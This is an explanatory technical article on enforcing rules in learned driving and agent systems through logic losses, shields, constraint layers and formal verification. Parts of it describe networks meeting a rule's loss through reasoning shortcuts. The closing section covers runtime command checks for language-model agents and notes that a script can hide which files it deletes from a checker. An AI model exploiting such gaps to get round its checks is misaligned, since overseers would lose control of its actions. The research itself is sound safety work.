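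The method also replaces the fixed penalty weight. It treats the rule's cost as a random quantity with spread δ and estimates δ from the current average cost. The loss includes (cost/δ)², so the rule counts for more as the average cost falls.

This remedy changes how training proceeds, but the loss is still zero whenever the rule holds, including when P is false for every image. A low loss therefore can't show that the network avoided the shortcut. The evidence that it did is its accuracy on sixes, which the team could measure only because it had labels for them.

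For an agent, the corresponding check counts compliance only where the condition is actually true. Suppose a car meets 50 red lights, but its detector reports only five. The car stops at those five and drives through the other 45. If the detector gives "red" a truth degree of 0 at those 45, the rule evaluates as fully true in all 50 situations, although the car obeyed it in only 10 percent of them.

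Modal statements can also hold vacuously when no situation is left to contradict them. In Sulc's code-review system, the reviewers' reports can rule out every explanation, including "correct". "The change is certainly correct" and "the change is certainly wrong" are then both true. For half of the changes, at least one reviewer gave a report that was impossible according to the learned relation. The system therefore ignores any report that would rule out the last remaining explanation. Without this precaution, its accuracy fell from 86.7 to 78.1 percent.

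### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also satisfy a rule when the condition is true but the predicates stand for the wrong things, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. ROAD-R includes rules that no light is red and green at once and that only traffic lights show red or green. These rules still hold if "red" and "green" swap meanings, so a detector that reports every red light as green and every green light as red breaks none of them. A policy trained with this detector on "red implies not move" could have zero loss and still drive through every red light. A few labelled pictures of red lights would reveal the mistake.

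The problem is harder to notice if the training data contain only the final decision. Suppose a car's network learns from recordings of when a driver stopped and the rule "stop exactly when the light is red or someone is on the crossing". There are four possible situations: neither, a red light only, a pedestrian only, and both. The network has to classify "neither" correctly, because it is the only situation in which the driver goes on. It can classify each of the other three as any of those three and still predict every stop correctly. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 interpretations fit the recordings, and only one of them is right.

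In one of the wrong interpretations, the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. This does no harm until another rule treats the two differently. For example, if the designer adds an exception that lets the car pass red lights when an ambulance is behind it, the car may drive at a pedestrian. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues used a similar example in their 2023 analysis of reasoning shortcuts.

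More recordings of the same kind don't rule out any of the 27 interpretations, since all of them fit perfectly. Changing the connectives doesn't help either, because all the t-norms agree when every truth degree is 0 or 1. Labels for "red" reduce the 27 interpretations to four, three of which are wrong. In those three, the network makes mistakes about pedestrians only at red lights, where the driver stops anyway. Labels for pedestrians at red lights remove the remaining errors.

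### From the predicate to the road

Human labels can be wrong too. Khan and colleagues also used their rules to check the human labels in their dataset before training on them. Removing every contradiction took four rounds, and annotators corrected the labels of 6,276 tracked objects, about one in nine. This check finds only labels that contradict a rule, so it would miss a van labelled as a car in every frame.

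Giunchiglia and colleagues left out one rule, that nothing moves both towards the car and away from it, only because labelling errors broke it.

A rule can also hold for a dataset's labels but not for real traffic. ROAD-R includes the rule "a cyclist cannot brake". Cyclists do brake, but the dataset's definition of the label "brake" mentions lit brake lights, which bicycles don't usually have. The rule works for checking labels, but a car relying on it in traffic might fail to predict that a cyclist will slow down.

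A car can run a red light because its detector missed the light or because its policy ignored a detected one. The chance of a violation is at most the sum of the chances of these two errors, and the violation loss measures only the second. If the detector misses 2 percent of red lights and the car drives on whenever it detects no red light, the car runs 2 percent of them even if its policy never ignores a detected one. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of running at least one of 100 red lights is about 87 percent.

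### What the theorems cover

None of the theorems about these networks guarantees that a policy with a low violation loss will follow the rules. The convergence and probability theorems of Riegel and colleagues concern what follows from given statements, so they don't limit what a policy does with a new camera image. Li and colleagues prove that their training procedure converges, but it can converge to points where accuracy and rule satisfaction can't both be improved, and the rule may still be broken there.

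For modal networks, a loss of zero doesn't even ensure that an obligation holds fully in the learned relation. Sulc's loss uses the upper truth bound, so a value of zero guarantees only that the obligation holds to degree 1 − τ log n, where n is the number of situations and τ is the temperature. At the usual temperature of 0.1, that degree is 0.89 for three situations and 0.58 for 70. Lowering the temperature to 0.02 raises the degree for 70 situations to 0.92. The lower bound never exceeds the degree to which the obligation holds, so a designer should report that bound after training instead of the loss.

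Training may also fail to find the right solution even when that solution has a lower loss. In the theory-of-mind study, Sulc first trained the network with a loss based on the truth bounds. All five runs produced the answer that every person had seen every event, although the correct answer would have given a lower loss.

In a tutorial paragraph headed "No guarantees", Sulc says that a high value for the smooth □ implies a high value for the exact □ in the learned relation, but that this relation is only one of many that fit the data. Which relation the designer gets depends on the starting values and the training method. The loss does not reveal whether the designer wrote down the wrong rule, and errors in the networks that compute the predicates carry over into the relation.

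## Enforcing or verifying the rule outside the loss

A designer who needs more than a low violation loss can correct the network's outputs, block its actions before they run, or prove a property of the trained network. These methods support stronger claims than a low loss does, but the designer has to supply more, and the claims hold only under certain assumptions.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What it guarantees | Main assumption | Main cost |
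|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output correction or constraint layer | A rule about the outputs | Every output satisfies the rule | The labels match the world | Heavy computation for large sets of rules |
| Shield | A rule and a model of what each action can lead to | The agent never enters a state that breaks the rule | The model includes everything that can happen, and the agent knows its state | The number of states, and more cautious behaviour |
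| Probabilistic shield | A rule and probabilities for the facts it mentions | A violation is at most as likely as without the shield | The probabilities are right | A probability calculation at every step |
| Verification | A trained network, a region of inputs and a property | The property holds at every point in the region | Real inputs fall inside the region | Computing time, which can grow exponentially |
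| Certified training | A region and a property, before training | The same as verification, if a computed bound reaches zero | The same as verification | Slower training and usually lower accuracy |

### Moving an output to the nearest permitted one

Suppose a detector gives "red" 0.9 and "green" 0.6 for the same lamp, and the rule is that a lamp can't be both. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector outputs both labels. A correction step then chooses red only, green only or neither, whichever has the lowest penalty. If the penalty for changing a label is the distance between its score and the threshold, the penalty is 0.1 for dropping "green", 0.4 for dropping "red" and 0.5 for dropping both, so the step outputs red only. The correction step in the ROAD-R study works similarly, with more refined penalties.

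A constraint layer can instead adjust the scores to satisfy the rule. The Łukasiewicz version of the rule is fully true when the two scores add up to at most 1. Here the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, which add up to 1.5. Subtracting half of the excess from each gives the nearest permitted pair, 0.65 and 0.35. Each new score has a derivative of 1/2 with respect to its own old score and −1/2 with respect to the other, so the designer can train the network with the layer in place.

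Correcting the reported labels gives no such gradient, because a small change in either score still leaves "red only" as the answer. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) describes this as a major challenge for general rules that involve discrete choices, and adds that recent methods for making such choices differentiable can't guarantee that the output satisfies the rule exactly. If the designer moves the scores instead, the thresholded labels can still break rules with three or more parts, so the designer has to correct the labels as well.

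Neither kind of correction knows the true colour. If the lamp is green, "red only" satisfies the rule and is still wrong.

Upreti and Belle point out that each existing method of this kind covers only a specific class of constraints. One layer handles linear inequalities by clamping each output to the permitted region, and a later version also handles regions with gaps, such as "either stop or drive at 20 or more". MultiplexNet handles rules that list alternatives, but according to *DisjunctiveNet* the rule has to be the same for every input. "Never report red and green together" meets this condition, but "If the light is red, do not move" doesn't if the colour is part of the policy's input, because the permitted actions then depend on the colour.

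### Giving forbidden outputs zero probability

Semantic probabilistic layers, which Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2022, assign a probability to each complete combination of labels. The layer sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The table shows this calculation for the same lamp, initially treating the two scores as independent probabilities.

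| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Red only | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Green only | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0 |

The layer divides the probability of each permitted combination by their total probability, 0.46. The rule holds whether the system reports the most likely combination or draws one at random.

Listing all combinations is impractical for a rule set as large as ROAD-R's. The layer therefore uses a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes the total without listing them and can also represent dependence between labels. The main difficulty is building the circuit from the rules, since the circuit's size can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

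The system has to report a whole combination of labels rather than apply a threshold to each one. If exactly one of three labels must hold and each has probability 1/3, a threshold of 0.5 rejects all three and breaks the rule.

Rescaling can also hide a serious error. If the detector assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of "red" and "green", the permitted combinations have a total probability of only 0.02. After rescaling, "red only" and "green only" each have a probability of almost 0.5. The designer should record the total before rescaling, because a very low value means that the network put most of its probability on combinations the rule forbids.

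### Shields that look ahead

Checking one output at a time isn't enough if an action is harmless now but makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a car approaches a red light on a road divided into cells. At each step it can lower its speed by 1, keep it or raise it by 1, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. From speed v it needs (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop. The table shows its options at speed 2, five cells before the stop line.

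| Action | New speed | Cells left | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 4 | 0 | Allows |
| Keep speed | 2 | 3 | 1 | Allows |
| Accelerate | 3 | 2 | 3 | Blocks |

A filter that checked only the next position would let the car accelerate, because the car would still be two cells short of the line.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields of this kind to reinforcement learning in 2018. The shield's software works out the safe states before the agent starts:

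1. It begins with every state in which the rule isn't broken.
2. It removes each state in which every action could lead outside the set.
3. It repeats the second step until no more states drop out.

The shield then allows only actions whose possible outcomes all stay in the set. The guarantee holds for any policy, including an untrained one, so the agent doesn't have to break the rule to learn it. If two duties conflict in every situation, the procedure removes all the states, and the designer learns before training that no policy can obey both. The text-game shield of Kimura and colleagues only compared each proposed action with the rules, without looking ahead.

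The guarantee fails if the model leaves something out. Under the shield, a car at speed 2 with one cell left counts as safe, because it can brake to speed 1 and then stop. If a wet road makes the brakes fail for one step, the car moves two cells and crosses the line. A designer who expects this can include one failed braking step in the model. A car at speed v then needs v more cells to stop, so the stopping distance at speed 2 rises from one cell to three. This makes the car safer on wet roads, but it also has to slow down earlier when the road is dry.

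A faulty sensor has a similar effect. Suppose the distance sensor reports three cells when only two are left, so the shield lets the car keep speed 2. The car then reaches the line at speed 2 and can't stop in time. Adding the largest expected sensor error to the required distance fixes this, as long as the real error is never larger.

The number of states limits how detailed the model can be. Twenty true-or-false facts give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion.

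### Shields that use probabilities

In 2023, Yang, Marra and colleagues introduced probabilistic logic shields for agents with uncertain sensors. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results.

If the light is red with probability 0.9, moving is safe with probability 0.1 and staying is safe with probability 1. If the policy gives "move" 0.6 and "stay" 0.4, multiplying each by its probability of being safe gives 0.06 and 0.4. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives a probability of moving of 0.06/0.46 = 0.13. The chance of driving through a red light falls from 0.54 to 0.12.

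The shield never makes the agent less safe if the probabilities are correct. Let s be the probability that an action is safe. Without the shield, the chance of a safe step is the average of s under the policy. With the shield, it is the average of s² divided by the average of s. The average of a square is never below the square of the average, so the chance with the shield is at least as high as the chance without it.

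All of these operations have gradients, so the agent can learn through the shield, but the shield no longer guarantees that the agent follows the rule. It rules out an action completely only if it assigns zero probability to the action being safe, so the car in the example still drives through red in 12 percent of cases.

The result also depends on the detector. If the light is red but the detector gives "red" a probability of only 0.2, moving counts as safe with probability 0.8, and the shield lowers the chance of moving only from 0.6 to 0.55.

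### Proving a property for every input in a region

A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a property. It then proves that the property holds at every point in the region, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time without doing either.

Łukasiewicz rules suit this method because ReLU units express them exactly. Suppose a simulator supplies the truth degree of "red", and a simple policy computes move = ReLU(1.2 − red). The violation loss is ReLU(red + move − 1). The verifier can add this loss as one more layer and analyse the policy and the rule as a single ReLU network. With product connectives, the verifier would have to enclose the rule between approximate bounds.

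The simplest way to analyse the combined network is to pass intervals through it. If "red" lies between 0.8 and 1, "move" lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so the loss is at most 1 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.4. This bound is correct but loose, because "red" and "move" can't both be at their highest. Their sum is always 1.2, so the loss is 0.2 everywhere.

Splitting the region gives a better bound. On a piece of width w, the same calculation gives 0.2 + w, so four pieces of width 0.05 are enough to prove that the loss never exceeds 0.25. Practical tools also track how values depend on each other, which would give 0.2 here without any splitting. They split on individual ReLUs too, treating "switched on" and "switched off" as separate cases. If the bounds leave 30 ReLUs undecided, there can be about a billion cases.

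Zero Łukasiewicz loss doesn't always guarantee that the thresholded decision follows the rule, so the designer can give the verifier the rule in terms of the thresholds, for example "whenever 'red' is at least 0.8, 'move' is below 0.5". The standard format for verification problems accepts such inequalities, joined by "and" and "or".

### How often logic-trained networks pass

Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a network with a rule makes it easier to prove that the network obeys the rule. Their rule required a digit classifier to give the correct digit a raw score of at least 3, even when every pixel changed by up to ε. They trained with ε = 0.4 and ran the verifier Marabou on 500 test images, allowing 30 seconds per image. The last four columns give the percentage of finished checks in which Marabou proved the rule.

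| Training | Accuracy | No violation found by search | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule loss | 96.5 | 79.7 | 49.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| DL2 | 93.1 | 100 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 55.3 | 20.5 |
| Fuzzy | 94.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 92.7 | 52.2 | 9.2 |

Training with the rule helped a great deal, but the search for violations missed many of them. At ε = 0.4, Marabou finished 293 checks on the network trained with the fuzzy loss. It proved the rule for 27 images and found counterexamples for the other 266, which the search had missed. Another 207 checks ran out of time.

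The rule contains a single comparison and no connectives, so the fuzzy result is the same for Łukasiewicz, product and Gödel logic. It is also weak, because a network can satisfy it by giving all ten digits high scores. The team chose it partly because Marabou couldn't handle the softmax that produces probabilities. The network was tiny, with two small convolutional layers, and the experiment took almost 19 hours.

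A newer logic has produced much better results on some rules. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) replaces truth degrees clipped to the range from 0 to 1 with costs that can be any real number. One "and" adds the costs and another takes a smooth maximum, so training doesn't run into flat regions. The paper compares the logic with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics, including Łukasiewicz, and uses the same formula for training and verification.

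| Rule | New logic | DL2 | STL | Fuzzy logics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: small changes don't alter the class | 46.0 | at most 10.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Clothing: small changes don't alter the class | 23.2 | at most 10.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Clothing: no confusion of footwear with clothing | 97.4 | 31.0 | at most 28.4 | lower than 97.4 |

The figures are the percentages of test cases in which Marabou proved the rule. They vary a lot between runs, and the 46.0% figure has a standard deviation of 23.2 points. Even so, a Łukasiewicz loss looks like a poor choice for a designer who wants to verify a rule of this kind afterwards.

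Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that earlier guarantees about a loss of exactly zero are of little use, because in practice the loss never reaches zero. For rules without quantifiers, they prove that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the rule holds in their new logic, so a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a degree of about 0.90. This gives small losses a precise meaning, but a small loss still doesn't prove that the rule holds.

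### Training on a bound that covers the worst case

Certified training calculates an upper bound on the violation, as the interval method does, and lowers that bound instead of relying on a search for violations. In the example with the simple policy, it would train on the bound of 0.4 rather than the true loss of 0.2. Once the bound reaches zero, no input in the region breaks the rule.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies this idea to controllers for systems with random disturbances. It trains a second network as a certificate. If the certificate meets certain conditions in every state, it gives a lower limit on the probability that the system reaches its goal without entering a forbidden area. The method divides the states into cells and computes bounds on how far the certificate could violate each condition in each cell, and a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

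The paper also describes a version that needs less computation because it samples states. This version provides only a statistical guarantee, which allows for a small share of failures and a small chance that the guarantee itself is wrong.

The computation needed to divide the space grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, six variables give a million cells. Loose bounds also penalise networks that already obey the rule, which usually lowers accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues suggested in 2025 that their framework for logic losses could include certified training, but they haven't tested the combination.

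### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The yearly VNN-COMP competition gives a good picture of current tools. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools and 25 sets of problems. The table shows five of these sets. A network may be listed even if no tool solved its problems.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Region to check |
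|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | All states within fixed limits |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of sensor readings |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to chosen images |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Small changes to chosen images |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | From one changed pixel to all of them |

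The size of the region a proof covers matters as much as the size of the network. A proof for a small controller can cover every state the designer cares about, while one for an image network covers inputs close to particular pictures. The traffic sign problems used only three images per network, and another set of problems moved a camera by a hundredth of a millimetre.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. The judges recorded no wrong answers for it and five for the second-placed tool. They also found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and not on another, because they rounded numbers differently. A proof's guarantee therefore also depends on the deployed hardware computing what the verifier analysed. VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026, so newer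 tools may do better.

### The case for keeping the loss

A designer who has a shield or a constraint layer could drop the violation loss. One reason to keep it is that the network can learn something useful from it, as most of the ROAD-R networks did from the Łukasiewicz loss.

A second reason is that a policy trained with the rule may need the shield less often. If the policy gives "move" a probability of 0.6 at red lights, the shield has to intervene at 60 percent of them, and if training lowers the probability to 0.1, it intervenes at 10 percent. Each intervention replaces the policy's choice with one that may fit badly with its next moves and may lead to situations the policy has little experience of. A third reason applies to designers who hope to prove the rule, because networks trained without it almost never passed verification at the larger values of ε.

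Adding a rule loss doesn't always bring these benefits. With the ROAD-R losses, about as many predictions needed correction as before, and in SymDQN the rule loss lowered the filtered agent's score. The designer should count interventions and measure task performance with and without the loss. If the loss improves neither, the designer can use the hard method alone.

### From the predicates to the world

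A shield removes the policy's errors but not the detector's, so the car can still drive through any red light that its detector misses.

Verifying the detector as well is harder, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a red light. The designer can therefore check whether small changes to a known picture alter the detector's output, but not whether the car stops at every red light. One workaround is to put an image-generating network in front of the one under test. A problem set that Kaulen and colleagues describe does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The verifier varies the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce from those values, but it applies to real taxiways only if the generator's images resemble them.

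Software can help connect a proof about a network to the rest of the system. In *Vehicle* (2024), the designer writes one specification in ordinary quantities, along with the function that converts them into network inputs. The tool translates the specification into one form for training and another for verification, and can export the verified property to a proof assistant. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends the export to different proof assistants. In its car example, an engineer can use the proof assistant to combine the verified property with equations for how the car moves.

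Without such a step, the proof covers only single outputs. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a separate competition for systems in which the network's output changes its next input, as it does when a network controls a moving car. Proofs about these systems need a model of the environment, so they can fail for the same reasons a shield can.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents, which act by writing commands for other software, already use simple forms of enforcement. Many systems give zero probability to any next word that would break a required format, much as a semantic probabilistic layer does with forbidden labels. This ensures that a command is well formed, but not that it is permitted.

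Other systems check each command before it runs. AgentSpec (Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that name an event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. It resembles a filter more than a shield with a model of the environment, because it doesn't work out in advance which states are safe.

Verification of language models is much further away. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2025 has 138 million parameters, while language models often have billions. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than simpler networks, and the competition's vision transformer benchmark uses models with only two or three layers. The benchmark closest to language model verification uses a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that could screen messages to a medical chatbot. A language model turns each sentence into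 a list of numbers, and the verifier checks every point in a box around the lists for several rewordings of the sentence. The proof covers the classifier but not the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

No published work appears to combine a Łukasiewicz loss with a formal guarantee for a language-model agent. Part of the difficulty is that some predicates are hard to evaluate. A checker can read the file path in a delete command and compare it with a list of permitted folders. But if the agent runs a script that deletes files, the command doesn't show which ones, so the checker has to analyse the script or restrict its access.
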